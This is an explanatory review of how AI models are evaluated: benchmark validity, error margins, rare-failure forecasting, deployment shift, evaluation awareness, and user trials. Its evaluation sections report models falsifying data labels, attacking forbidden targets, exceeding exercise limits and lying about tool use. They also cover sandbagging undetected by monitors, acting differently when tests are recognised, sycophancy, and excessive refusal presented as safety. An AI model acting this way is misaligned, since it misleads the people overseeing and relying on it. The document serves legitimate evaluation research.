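Small changes in wording can alter a test's result. Some tests of stereotyping compare the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences that differ only in the group they mention, such as "he" and "she". Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Minimal Pair*, found that such comparisons can give logically inconsistent results when researchers express the same stereotype with a different attribute. They recommend varying both the group and the attribute, so that the result does not depend on one choice of words.

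The way evaluators present a task can also affect how models rank. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared its model rankings with those from HELM, an established collection of benchmark results. Unlike the paper's prompts, HELM's included worked examples. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.74 on ten benchmarks, but 0.25 on four others that required a short written answer to match exactly. These correlations are rough because only three models appeared in both collections. Desai and colleagues still considered the problem serious enough to drop the four benchmarks.

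When answers are too varied for exact matching, evaluators often use another language model as the grader. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 such graders in about 541,000 judgments. One common check is how often the grader agrees with people, but some agreement happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

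A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. On MT-Bench, where graders choose the better of two answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 84.9% of the time, but its kappa was 0.51. All 21 graders had a gap of roughly 34 to 41 points between the two measures. Correcting for chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the agreement rate also leaves out cases that people judged a tie.

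Graders can also be reliable without being valid. Norman and colleagues showed graders each pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased grader would choose the first position half the time. Qwen 3 8B chose one position about 69% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 63%. Both gave nearly the same verdicts when the researchers repeated the test, so checking consistency alone would have missed the bias. Other graders, including Claude Opus 4.6, showed almost no position preference. Evaluators can easily detect this bias by swapping the answers. They can also give the grader a reference answer. In the mathematics test by Chandak and colleagues, DeepSeek v3's agreement with the automatic check was 0.98 with a reference answer and 0.72 without.

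### How much of a lead is noise

Even a perfectly valid benchmark contains only a sample of the questions that evaluators could have asked, so luck affects the score. The standard error estimates how much. If a model answers a proportion p of n questions correctly, then:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a model that answers 80% of 500 questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of error, about 3.5 points either way.

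Suppose a second model scores 82%. Because both scores are uncertain, the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. That is about 2.5 points, which gives a 95% margin of error of 4.9 points. The 2-point lead could therefore easily be noise. Evaluators would need about 3,000 questions to reduce the margin to 2 points by this method.

They can often do better with a paired comparison, which looks at the two models' answers question by question. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about which is better. Only the others matter. If the first model alone is right on b questions and the second alone on c, the standard error of the difference is:

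√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

A 2-point lead on 500 questions means the second model answered ten more correctly. If it alone was right on 12 questions and the first model alone on 2, the margin of error is about 1.5 points, and the lead exceeds it. For a split of 20 to 10, the margin is 2.1 points and the result is borderline. For a split of 80 to 70, the margin is 4.8 points, and pairing has hardly helped. Paired comparison narrows the margin when two models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, as successive versions of one model often do.

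All these formulas treat the questions as a random sample of the ones that matter, and they account only for sampling error. A benchmark with a million leaked questions would have a tiny standard error and still be misleading. Measuring rare failures requires much larger samples.

### Whether flawed benchmarks still rank models usefully

A practical evaluator might accept all these faults but argue that benchmarks still rank models in roughly the right order. Wallach and colleagues reply that tests which "kind of work" are no longer good enough now that so many people use the models. This reply is about the stakes and doesn't settle how accurate the rankings are.

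Desai and colleagues tested this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 48 of which they kept for the main analysis. They grouped the benchmarks by concept and checked whether those in the same group ranked the models alike. Capability benchmarks mostly did, but reasoning tests agreed with knowledge tests about as well as they agreed with each other. The objection is therefore fairly sound for someone who wants to know which models are generally more capable, at least when the gaps are large. But a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark is poor evidence of reasoning as distinct from knowledge.

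Safety benchmarks did much worse, with correlations often close to zero or negative among tests of bias, of refusal, and of the ability to recognise unsafe content. A model that ranked well on one bias test could rank badly on another. Weak correlations mean that a single test cannot represent the whole concept, but they do not prove that the tests are bad, since "bias" may cover several unrelated things.

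Format explains part of the pattern. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, using the same answer format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as testing the same concept. Scores for gender bias and racial bias from the same benchmark also agreed more closely than scores for gender bias from different benchmarks.

Scores on some safety benchmarks largely track general capability. Ren and colleagues reported this for many safety benchmarks in 2024, and Desai and colleagues found it for tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour. Model rankings on those tests were more closely related to capability than to one another. This pattern does not hold for all safety tests. Models that scored well at refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on tests of over-refusal, which check whether a model also refuses harmless ones. A developer that reports only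 how well its model refuses harmful requests may be presenting excessive caution as safety.

BBQ, a test of social bias, shows how a test meant to measure a social impact can measure a capability instead. One of its questions says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may choose John, but so may a model that reasons badly, and BBQ's accuracy score treats both as the same mistake. That score correlated more strongly with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. According to Desai and colleagues, it is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model.

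## From test results to behaviour at the scale of real use

A valid test can still poorly predict what a model will do after release, partly because of scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that a test set usually contains hundreds or thousands of prompts, while widely used models handle billions a day. Users also ask about different things than testers do, and often use the model through products that give it different instructions and tools. The model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

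### Rare failures

Suppose testers draw n prompts at random from those that users will send, and the model fails on none of them. If its true failure rate is p, it passes any one prompt with probability 1 − p, and all n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit on p is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation holds for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

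With 10,000 prompts and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03%. A chatbot that holds 100 million conversations a day could therefore fail 30,000 times a day and still be consistent with the test result. The true number may be far lower, or zero. But to bring the limit down to one failure a day, testers would need to run about 300 million prompts without a failure.

A test with too few runs can miss rare behaviour. OpenAI reports that when Apollo Research gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. If Apollo had stopped at 100 runs, it would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. The older GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, so 100 runs were enough to find the behaviour in that model.

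The formula applies only if testers recognise every failure. If an automated grader catches only half of them, the limit doubles to about 6/n. The prompts must also be a random sample of real use, which is rarely true of safety tests. Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Evaluation* that finding no failures is not evidence that there are none unless testers can justify which population they sampled and how.

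For example, OpenAI gave Astra very hard security challenges and planted a tempting target that it had no permission to attack. Astra never attacked the target, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning effort. More runs would lower the upper limit on Astra's rate of attack in this kind of challenge, but would provide little evidence about whether it respects other restrictions. OpenAI gives a similar warning.

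### Forecasting failures that a test did not find

Testers can learn more from the same prompts by running each one many times. A prompt that the model normally refuses may still produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues call the chance of such an answer the prompt's elicitation probability. They estimate it for each prompt in a small test, then use the highest estimates to forecast the highest probability among a much larger number of prompts.

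Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻³. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3. In the pattern that Jones and colleagues found, it falls by about the same proportion with each tenfold increase in prompts, so the next two exponents would be 2.25 and 1.69. The riskiest prompt in 10,000 would elicit the behaviour about 0.6% of the time, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 2% of the time. Evaluators can thus use a test of 1,000 prompts to estimate the risk from worse prompts that the test doesn't include.

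The method rests on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). For many kinds of data, the share S(ψ) of prompts that score above ψ then follows a simple rule at the top end:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. To find the score that only one prompt in n will exceed, they set S(ψ) to 1/n, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a.

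They checked the forecasts on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they generated 100,000 prompts, made a forecast from a small part of the set and compared it with the result from a much larger part. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes and models, the figure was 72%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were very large. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the scores instead of the highest ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the original method.

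Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and looked for useful instructions. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the riskiest prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts.

Blocking the riskiest prompts may not be enough, because many small risks add up. If users send 100,000 prompts and each has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

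The forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the test, and the models (Claude 3 and 3.5) are now old. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to hold up to billions of prompts, but they could not check this because generating that many would cost too much. They also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, but in real use attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail, and ordinary users find new uses for a more capable model.

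### A different mix of uses

A model's overall failure rate depends on what people use it for. Suppose it fails on 0.1% of everyday questions and 2% of medical ones. If 90% of the test prompts are everyday questions and 10% are medical, the overall rate is:

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%

If real use turns out to be half everyday and half medical, the rate is:

0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 2% = 1.05%

The model has not changed, but it now fails more than three times as often as the test suggested.

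Testers who know the failure rate for each group can correct the total by multiplying each rate by that group's share of real use and adding the results. This reweighting lets them test extra prompts from a risky group, which makes the estimate for that group more precise, without distorting the total. In a 90/10 test of 10,000 prompts, only 1,000 are medical, so even if none of those fail, the upper limit on the medical failure rate is 0.3%.

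Reweighting fails if the test omitted a group, or if the questions within a group become harder. It also fails for prompts that testers chose because they cause trouble, since nobody knows what share of real use those prompts represent. Such prompts can still inform a decision. Palia and colleagues point out that one verified case of serious help with a chemical weapon may be enough to restrict a model, however rare such cases are.

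Small differences in a prompt's wording can affect test results as much as its subject does. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute study of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in which scores differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the prompt was phrased as a question. A test made up of questions could therefore be misleading about a model whose users mostly make statements.

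The mix of user requests also changes over time. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) tracked weekly failure rates in ChatGPT. For the typical type of failure, the rate varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next. OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during these periods, so changes in user requests cannot account for all of the variation.

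### Changes between the test and the product

Further training, new instructions and added tools can all change a model's failure rate after the test. OpenAI measured the effect of instructions in simulated workplaces, where an agent could cause harm such as making an unauthorised purchase or leaking data. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unwanted outcome in 18.8% of tests. When the instructions included a policy on when to ask for the user's approval, the rate fell to 8.0%. For the newer Astra, the same policy lowered the rate only from 3.4% to 3.0%. An evaluator who assumed that Astra would benefit as much as GPT-5.6 Sol would have greatly overestimated the policy's effect.

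Anthropic likewise found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where its instructions cover safety, than when testers accessed it directly without instructions. Results from Anthropic's own app may therefore overstate how well the model handles such requests in another company's product.

Palia and colleagues at Microsoft point out that a product can have the same weakness as the model it uses but fail at a different rate than the model did in tests. Access controls, for example, may stop a model's mistake from doing any damage. A product can also fail in ways that a test of the model would miss. A security assistant may accurately summarise the scans it ran but never have scanned the most important machines. Evaluators also have to check what happened, because an agent may report that it has issued a refund when the customer hasn't received the money.

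Palia and colleagues want anyone applying an old result to a new version to first list what has changed, explain which changes could affect the result and say what would require a new test. This is difficult when developers are still changing the product shortly before release. Apollo, for instance, tested a near-final version of Astra. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes a more serious case. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards and that its own outside red teamers had confirmed the fix, but the UK AI Security Institute could not verify the final configuration.

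### How hard testers tried

A model that succeeds on a test of a dangerous capability has that capability, at least under the test conditions, but a model that fails may have it too, because the testers may not have found the right prompt or provided the right tools. A capability score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, and weak elicitation can leave that bound far below its actual ability.

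The chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. A model that succeeds on 5% of independent attempts has a 54% chance of succeeding at least once in 15. The same applies to attacks on a model. OpenAI reports that, in Gray Swan's tests with hidden instructions, attacks had an estimated 8.5% chance of working at least once in 15 attempts against Astra with its safeguards on, and a 27.0% chance against GPT-5.6 Sol. Attackers in real use may try more than 15 times.

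Prompts that bring out a capability in one model may not do so in another. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use, and found that some questions that worked well on one model produced results close to guessing on another. If evaluators give every model the same prompts, they may mistake a poor choice of prompt for a lack of ability.

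A model that refuses a task can also look incapable of it. In some tests of Astra's dangerous capabilities, OpenAI counted refusals as successes. If a model solves 40% of tasks and refuses another 20%, this approach gives a score of 60%, a cautious estimate of what the model might do if somebody overcame the refusals. Its capability could still be higher, because better tools might help it solve some of the remaining 40%, which it tried and failed.

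Models can also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to sandbag, could do so undetected, even by monitors designed to catch it. This shows that Astra can hide its capabilities, but not that it tends to do so unprompted.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness affects tests of propensity most directly. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2% of real cases but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the tests, testers measure a rate of 1%. If it recognises 99% of them, they measure 0.02%, a hundredth of the true rate.

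Li and colleagues asked 12 models whether each of 746 conversations came from a test or from real use. They scored each model by how often it would rate a randomly chosen test conversation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

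These scores depend partly on which model wrote the conversation. All the models tended to rate conversations written by Claude as more realistic, and the identity of the writing model explained about 11% of the variation in ratings of real conversations. Li and colleagues adjusted for this only lightly because some of their groups of conversations were small.

Conventional tests can be much easier to recognise. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations from six groups of tests, and it correctly identified 98.9% to 100% of them. It also mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests, often when people were informally testing ChatGPT or asking for help with schoolwork. Its reasoning suggested that it relied on obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

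A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise consider that it is being tested. In tests of whether GPT-5.2 would scheme against its developers, its written reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. Its reasoning never mentioned one in the coding and mathematics tests, although the model could identify almost all of these as tests when asked.

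Recent models mention testing more often than earlier ones. OpenAI reports that Apollo found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's samples at one level of reasoning effort and 50.6% at the highest, compared with 27.7% of GPT-5.5's samples at the lower level. Anthropic also found significantly more such remarks from Claude Sonnet 5 than from earlier models. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give any assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned testing so often.

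These rates probably understate the problem, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Anthropic reports that this sometimes happens with Claude Mythos 5. Researchers can instead look for signs of awareness in a model's internal activity. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which changing the activity associated with awareness also changed the model's safety-related behaviour. Awareness can therefore affect results, but its effect on any particular test remains uncertain.

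Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. OpenAI describes how a model may correctly detect an alignment test but wrongly infer that the testers want it to follow every instruction, including dangerous ones. A model may also act carelessly because it infers that nothing in the test is real.

The UK AI Security Institute faced this second possibility when it put Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra's reasoning often addressed whether the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly recognises as fake, the result is much weaker evidence of danger. But in earlier security incidents,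 models from other companies had wrongly described real systems as simulated before exceeding their limits. The institute is running further experiments to find out how much this reasoning affects Astra's behaviour.

*The Evaluation Differential* proposes that developers narrow their safety claims when a model may behave differently in tests and in real use. For example, a developer could claim that a model rarely deceived users under specified test conditions, without claiming that this will hold for everyone who uses it. Bengio and colleagues warn that some dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release because models now detect tests and exploit loopholes in them more often.

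### Forecasts checked after release

Developers can avoid some of these problems by testing a new model on real conversations. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took users' conversations with an older model, removed the last reply from each, and had the new model write a replacement. An automated grader then counted the failures. After release, they ran the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compared the two failure rates.

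They applied the method to 20 types of failure each in GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The table shows eight of the results for GPT-5.4, as failures per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means that the model used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search.

| Failure | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
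| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that half of the forecasts across the three models were within a factor of about 1.5 of the observed rate. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as predicted. The forecast for emotional reliance was a small decrease, but the rate rose to about two and a half times its previous level.

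Forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but even a crude forecast can correlate well with observed rates because some failures are always much more common than others. Williams and colleagues therefore compared their forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the assumption that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. Their method did better on 11 of the 20 failures but had no overall advantage. It was more useful for the 11 failures whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, doing better on 8 of them.

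The method also predicted changes better than the difficult prompts that OpenAI normally uses to compare models. Of 13 large changes in the rate of prohibited content, it correctly predicted the direction of 12, while the difficult prompts correctly predicted 7. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism. Those prompts had produced no extremist content from any of the models, so they could not show whether it would become more or less common.

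Williams and colleagues registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release in March 2026. In April, after the release but before looking at the outcomes, they improved the method and revised the forecasts. The tests on the two earlier models were entirely retrospective. This is good evidence that the method can work, but not a record of forecasts made before release. The same grader marked both the simulated and the real conversations, so a consistent grading mistake would affect both rates and they would still match.

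The largest forecast errors came mostly from differences between the simulation and the live product. When the researchers removed this source of error, the largest remaining error was a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what users asked therefore added relatively little error to these forecasts, though they might add more if a new model had very different abilities. The study excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files.

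Using real conversations also made the test harder for models to recognise. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real ones. But OpenAI says the method cannot measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. The company still relies on red teaming and targeted tests for rare, severe risks.

Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and websites that may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools' responses and gave it access to a copy of the original code. A judge model then tried to tell real agent sessions from simulated ones, and chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

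OpenAI used this approach to forecast how Astra would behave as a coding agent for its own staff. In 54,218 tasks, the monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation was less convincing this time. The judge chose the simulated session 42.6% of the time, and Astra's reasoning showed awareness of testing in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions from several models. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed such awareness. The comparison of the two models is therefore fairly strong, but OpenAI cautions that it does not directly measure how safe Astra is for outside users.

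Only developers have large numbers of recent private conversations, but outsiders can use public ones. OpenAI tried forecasting failure rates from about 100,000 conversations in WildChat, a public collection that researchers gathered in 2023 and 2024 from people who had agreed to share their chats. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower failure rate 63.9% of the time. An outside evaluator could use such forecasts as a rough early warning of common failures in chat. Nobody has yet shown that a public collection works as well for agents.

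## From model performance to effects on users

The effect of a chatbot's answers depends on how people use them. A developer may correctly forecast how often a model will give bad medical advice without knowing how many users will follow it, or whether good advice will get anyone to a doctor sooner. Researchers can find out by studying users, but that takes much longer than running a benchmark. Drug developers face the same difficulty: a drug may change blood test results within weeks but take years to show an effect on survival.

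### When a score can stand in for an outcome

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that medical researchers use in place of the outcome patients care about, usually because it is quicker to obtain. Blood pressure, for example, often stands in for strokes. But a treatment can improve the surrogate and still harm patients. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with many irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but more than twice as many patients died on them as on the placebo.

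A surrogate can therefore predict the outcome well and still mislead. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out a stricter condition. If Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the outcome, then:

P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S)

Once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate measurement, learning which treatment the patient received should not change the forecast of the outcome. This holds only if the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. The heart drugs did not meet this condition because they could also trigger fatal heart rhythms.

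For a foundation model, the treatment is access to the model, or a change from an old version to a new one, and the proposed surrogate is a benchmark score. Suppose a new version of a chatbot scores five points higher on a medical exam. The score is a good surrogate if the new version affects users only through more accurate medical answers. But its responses may also be longer, include fewer questions or sound more confident. These differences can change what users do, and the exam doesn't measure them.

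A benchmark score is less direct evidence about effects on users than a blood pressure reading is about a patient's health, because doctors take the reading from the patient, while evaluators usually run benchmarks without any users.

Medical researchers test a surrogate by collecting many trials that measured both the surrogate and the real outcome, then checking whether the treatments that improved the surrogate most also improved the outcome most. Doing the same for a benchmark would require comparable trials of many models with different scores. Most existing trials cover a few models at one point in time, so they can show that a score failed as a surrogate in a particular case, but not how well it works in general.

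### What users contribute

The clearest comparison between a model alone and a model with a user comes from medicine. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 1,298 online participants, chosen to resemble the British adult population. Doctors wrote scenarios, such as a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to name the likely condition and decide what to do, such as seeing a family doctor or going to hospital. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which were leading models in late 2024. A control group used other sources, mostly search engines. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

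Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that models working alone identified the medical condition 95% of the time and the right action 56% of the time. People who used the same models identified the condition less than 35% of the time and the right action about 44% of the time. People who used search engines identified the condition more than 40% of the time. People who used the models were no better than the control group at choosing what to do.

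The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. Participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading answers (Nature Asia, 2026). Two participants described symptoms of the same condition, bleeding around the brain, to GPT-4o. One reported suddenly getting the worst headache ever, and the model correctly advised urgent care. The other called it a "terrible headache", and the model suggested a migraine and rest in a dark room, advice that could have killed a real patient. Some participants also ignored a correct diagnosis.

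A simple calculation shows how little the models' medical knowledge limited the result. Let a be the chance that a user describes the case well enough, b the chance that the model then names the right condition, and c the chance that the user accepts a right answer. Leaving aside users who would have known the condition anyway:

success = a × b × c

If b is 0.95 and success is 0.35, then a × c is about 0.37. A model with perfect medical knowledge (b = 1) would therefore raise users' success only from 35% to 37%. A model that asked about missing symptoms or explained its advice more clearly could raise success much more, even if its medical exam score stayed the same.

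The models and the participants worked on the same scenarios, so easier questions cannot explain the gap. But the participants were acting out a script. Someone with a real headache can describe it in more detail and has more reason to pay attention to the answer. The trial is strong evidence that these models' scores overstated how much they would help the public, but weaker evidence of how large the gap is among people who are actually ill.

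Users with some training can get much more from a model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 medical students, typically in their eighth semester. Those with a model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. In one case, a rare disease that inflames blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model got it right and none of the others did. Medical students know which symptoms matter and can judge whether an answer makes sense. This may explain why they benefited when members of the public didn't, although the two trials also used different cases.

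### Novices in a biology laboratory

Expertise also matters to whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Leading models outperform experts on tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems in virus experiments. But experts wrote those questions in technical language, and a novice may not know how to ask them or be able to tell when an answer is wrong.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people with little laboratory experience, giving them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet but not AI, while the other could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including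 Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with the filters that block dangerous biology requests turned off. Staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) did. The difference is far from statistically significant. The group with models had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference in its favor was in growing human cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, just short of statistical significance. The group with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

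The models may still have helped. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to complete the core tasks. So few people completed them that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. On this evidence, a very large benefit is unlikely for these models and users, and a modest one is fairly likely.

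The conversations help explain why expert-level scores did not produce expert-level work. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for another task, assembling pieces of DNA, they often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models submitted their first orders for materials sooner than those without, but ordered the correct materials about as often. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because people learn manual skills more easily by watching. Using the models more did not predict success in growing cells, so low use is not a good explanation for the result.

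Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, and novices have had more practice with them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, so it is of limited use for the biological risk thresholds that some developers apply to new models.

### What people think a model does for them

Users can be badly wrong about whether a model helps them, although asking them is much cheaper than running a trial. The slowdown among programmers that Bengio and colleagues cite comes from a trial by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 programmers complete 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, and when it was allowed, most programmers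 used the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%.

The biology trial had a similar mismatch. Between the second week and the eighth, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

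In August 2025, METR began a second programming trial with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The table compares the two trials, using figures from METR (2026). A minus sign means tasks took less time with AI.

| Group | Programmers | Change in time per task | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning programmers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
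| Second trial, new programmers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, and METR considers the new data very weak evidence of how much AI now helps. The main problem is that programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

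When programmers withhold tasks that AI speeds up, a study underestimates how much time AI saves. If AI halves the time for five of ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the others, the true saving is 25%. If a programmer withholds three of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the remaining seven show a saving of 14%. METR therefore thinks that its estimates understate the effect and that AI probably helped programmers more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

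Self-reports from 2026 are much more favourable. In a May survey, METR (2026) found that people typically believed AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave lower estimates of added value than any other group, possibly because they knew about the earlier programmers' mistake. The tools have improved enough that much of the reported gain may be real, but the survey cannot show how much.

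Employers want working software, and speed on a single task is only a surrogate for that. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes workplace data from the software company Faros AI on 22,000 programmers in 4,000 teams. Individual programmers produced more, but code review time, bugs and incidents per change all grew several times faster than output. The teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so other changes at work may account for part of the increase. Still, a trial that timed only the programmer writing the code would not measure the work left for colleagues.

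### Effects that bypass the score

Developers can also change how a model affects its users without changing its results on standard tests. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, to sound friendlier. They rewrote the models' replies from real conversations in a warmer style, trying to keep the content the same, and trained the models on the new replies.

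The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and on the mathematics problems of GSM8K, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU. But the warm models' error rates were higher on four other sets of questions, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general trivia.

The average increase was 7.4 points for questions without personal context, 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and about 11 points when the user stated a false belief. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which Bengio and colleagues repeat, but the average for questions without personal context is below that range.

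To check whether retraining alone had caused the errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. Depending on the conditions, the error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 percentage points above those of the originals to 13 points below. Warmth is therefore the most likely cause of the warm models' additional errors.

MMLU fails Prentice's condition for a surrogate here, because two models with the same score can differ in how reliably they answer a sad user. The researchers found the errors using fixed questions and no users, so the experiment does not support Bengio and colleagues' further conclusion that some harms appear only after a model is in use. A developer could run the same questions before release, with a sentence about the user's feelings added to each. Whether people would believe the wrong answers or act on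 them remains unknown.

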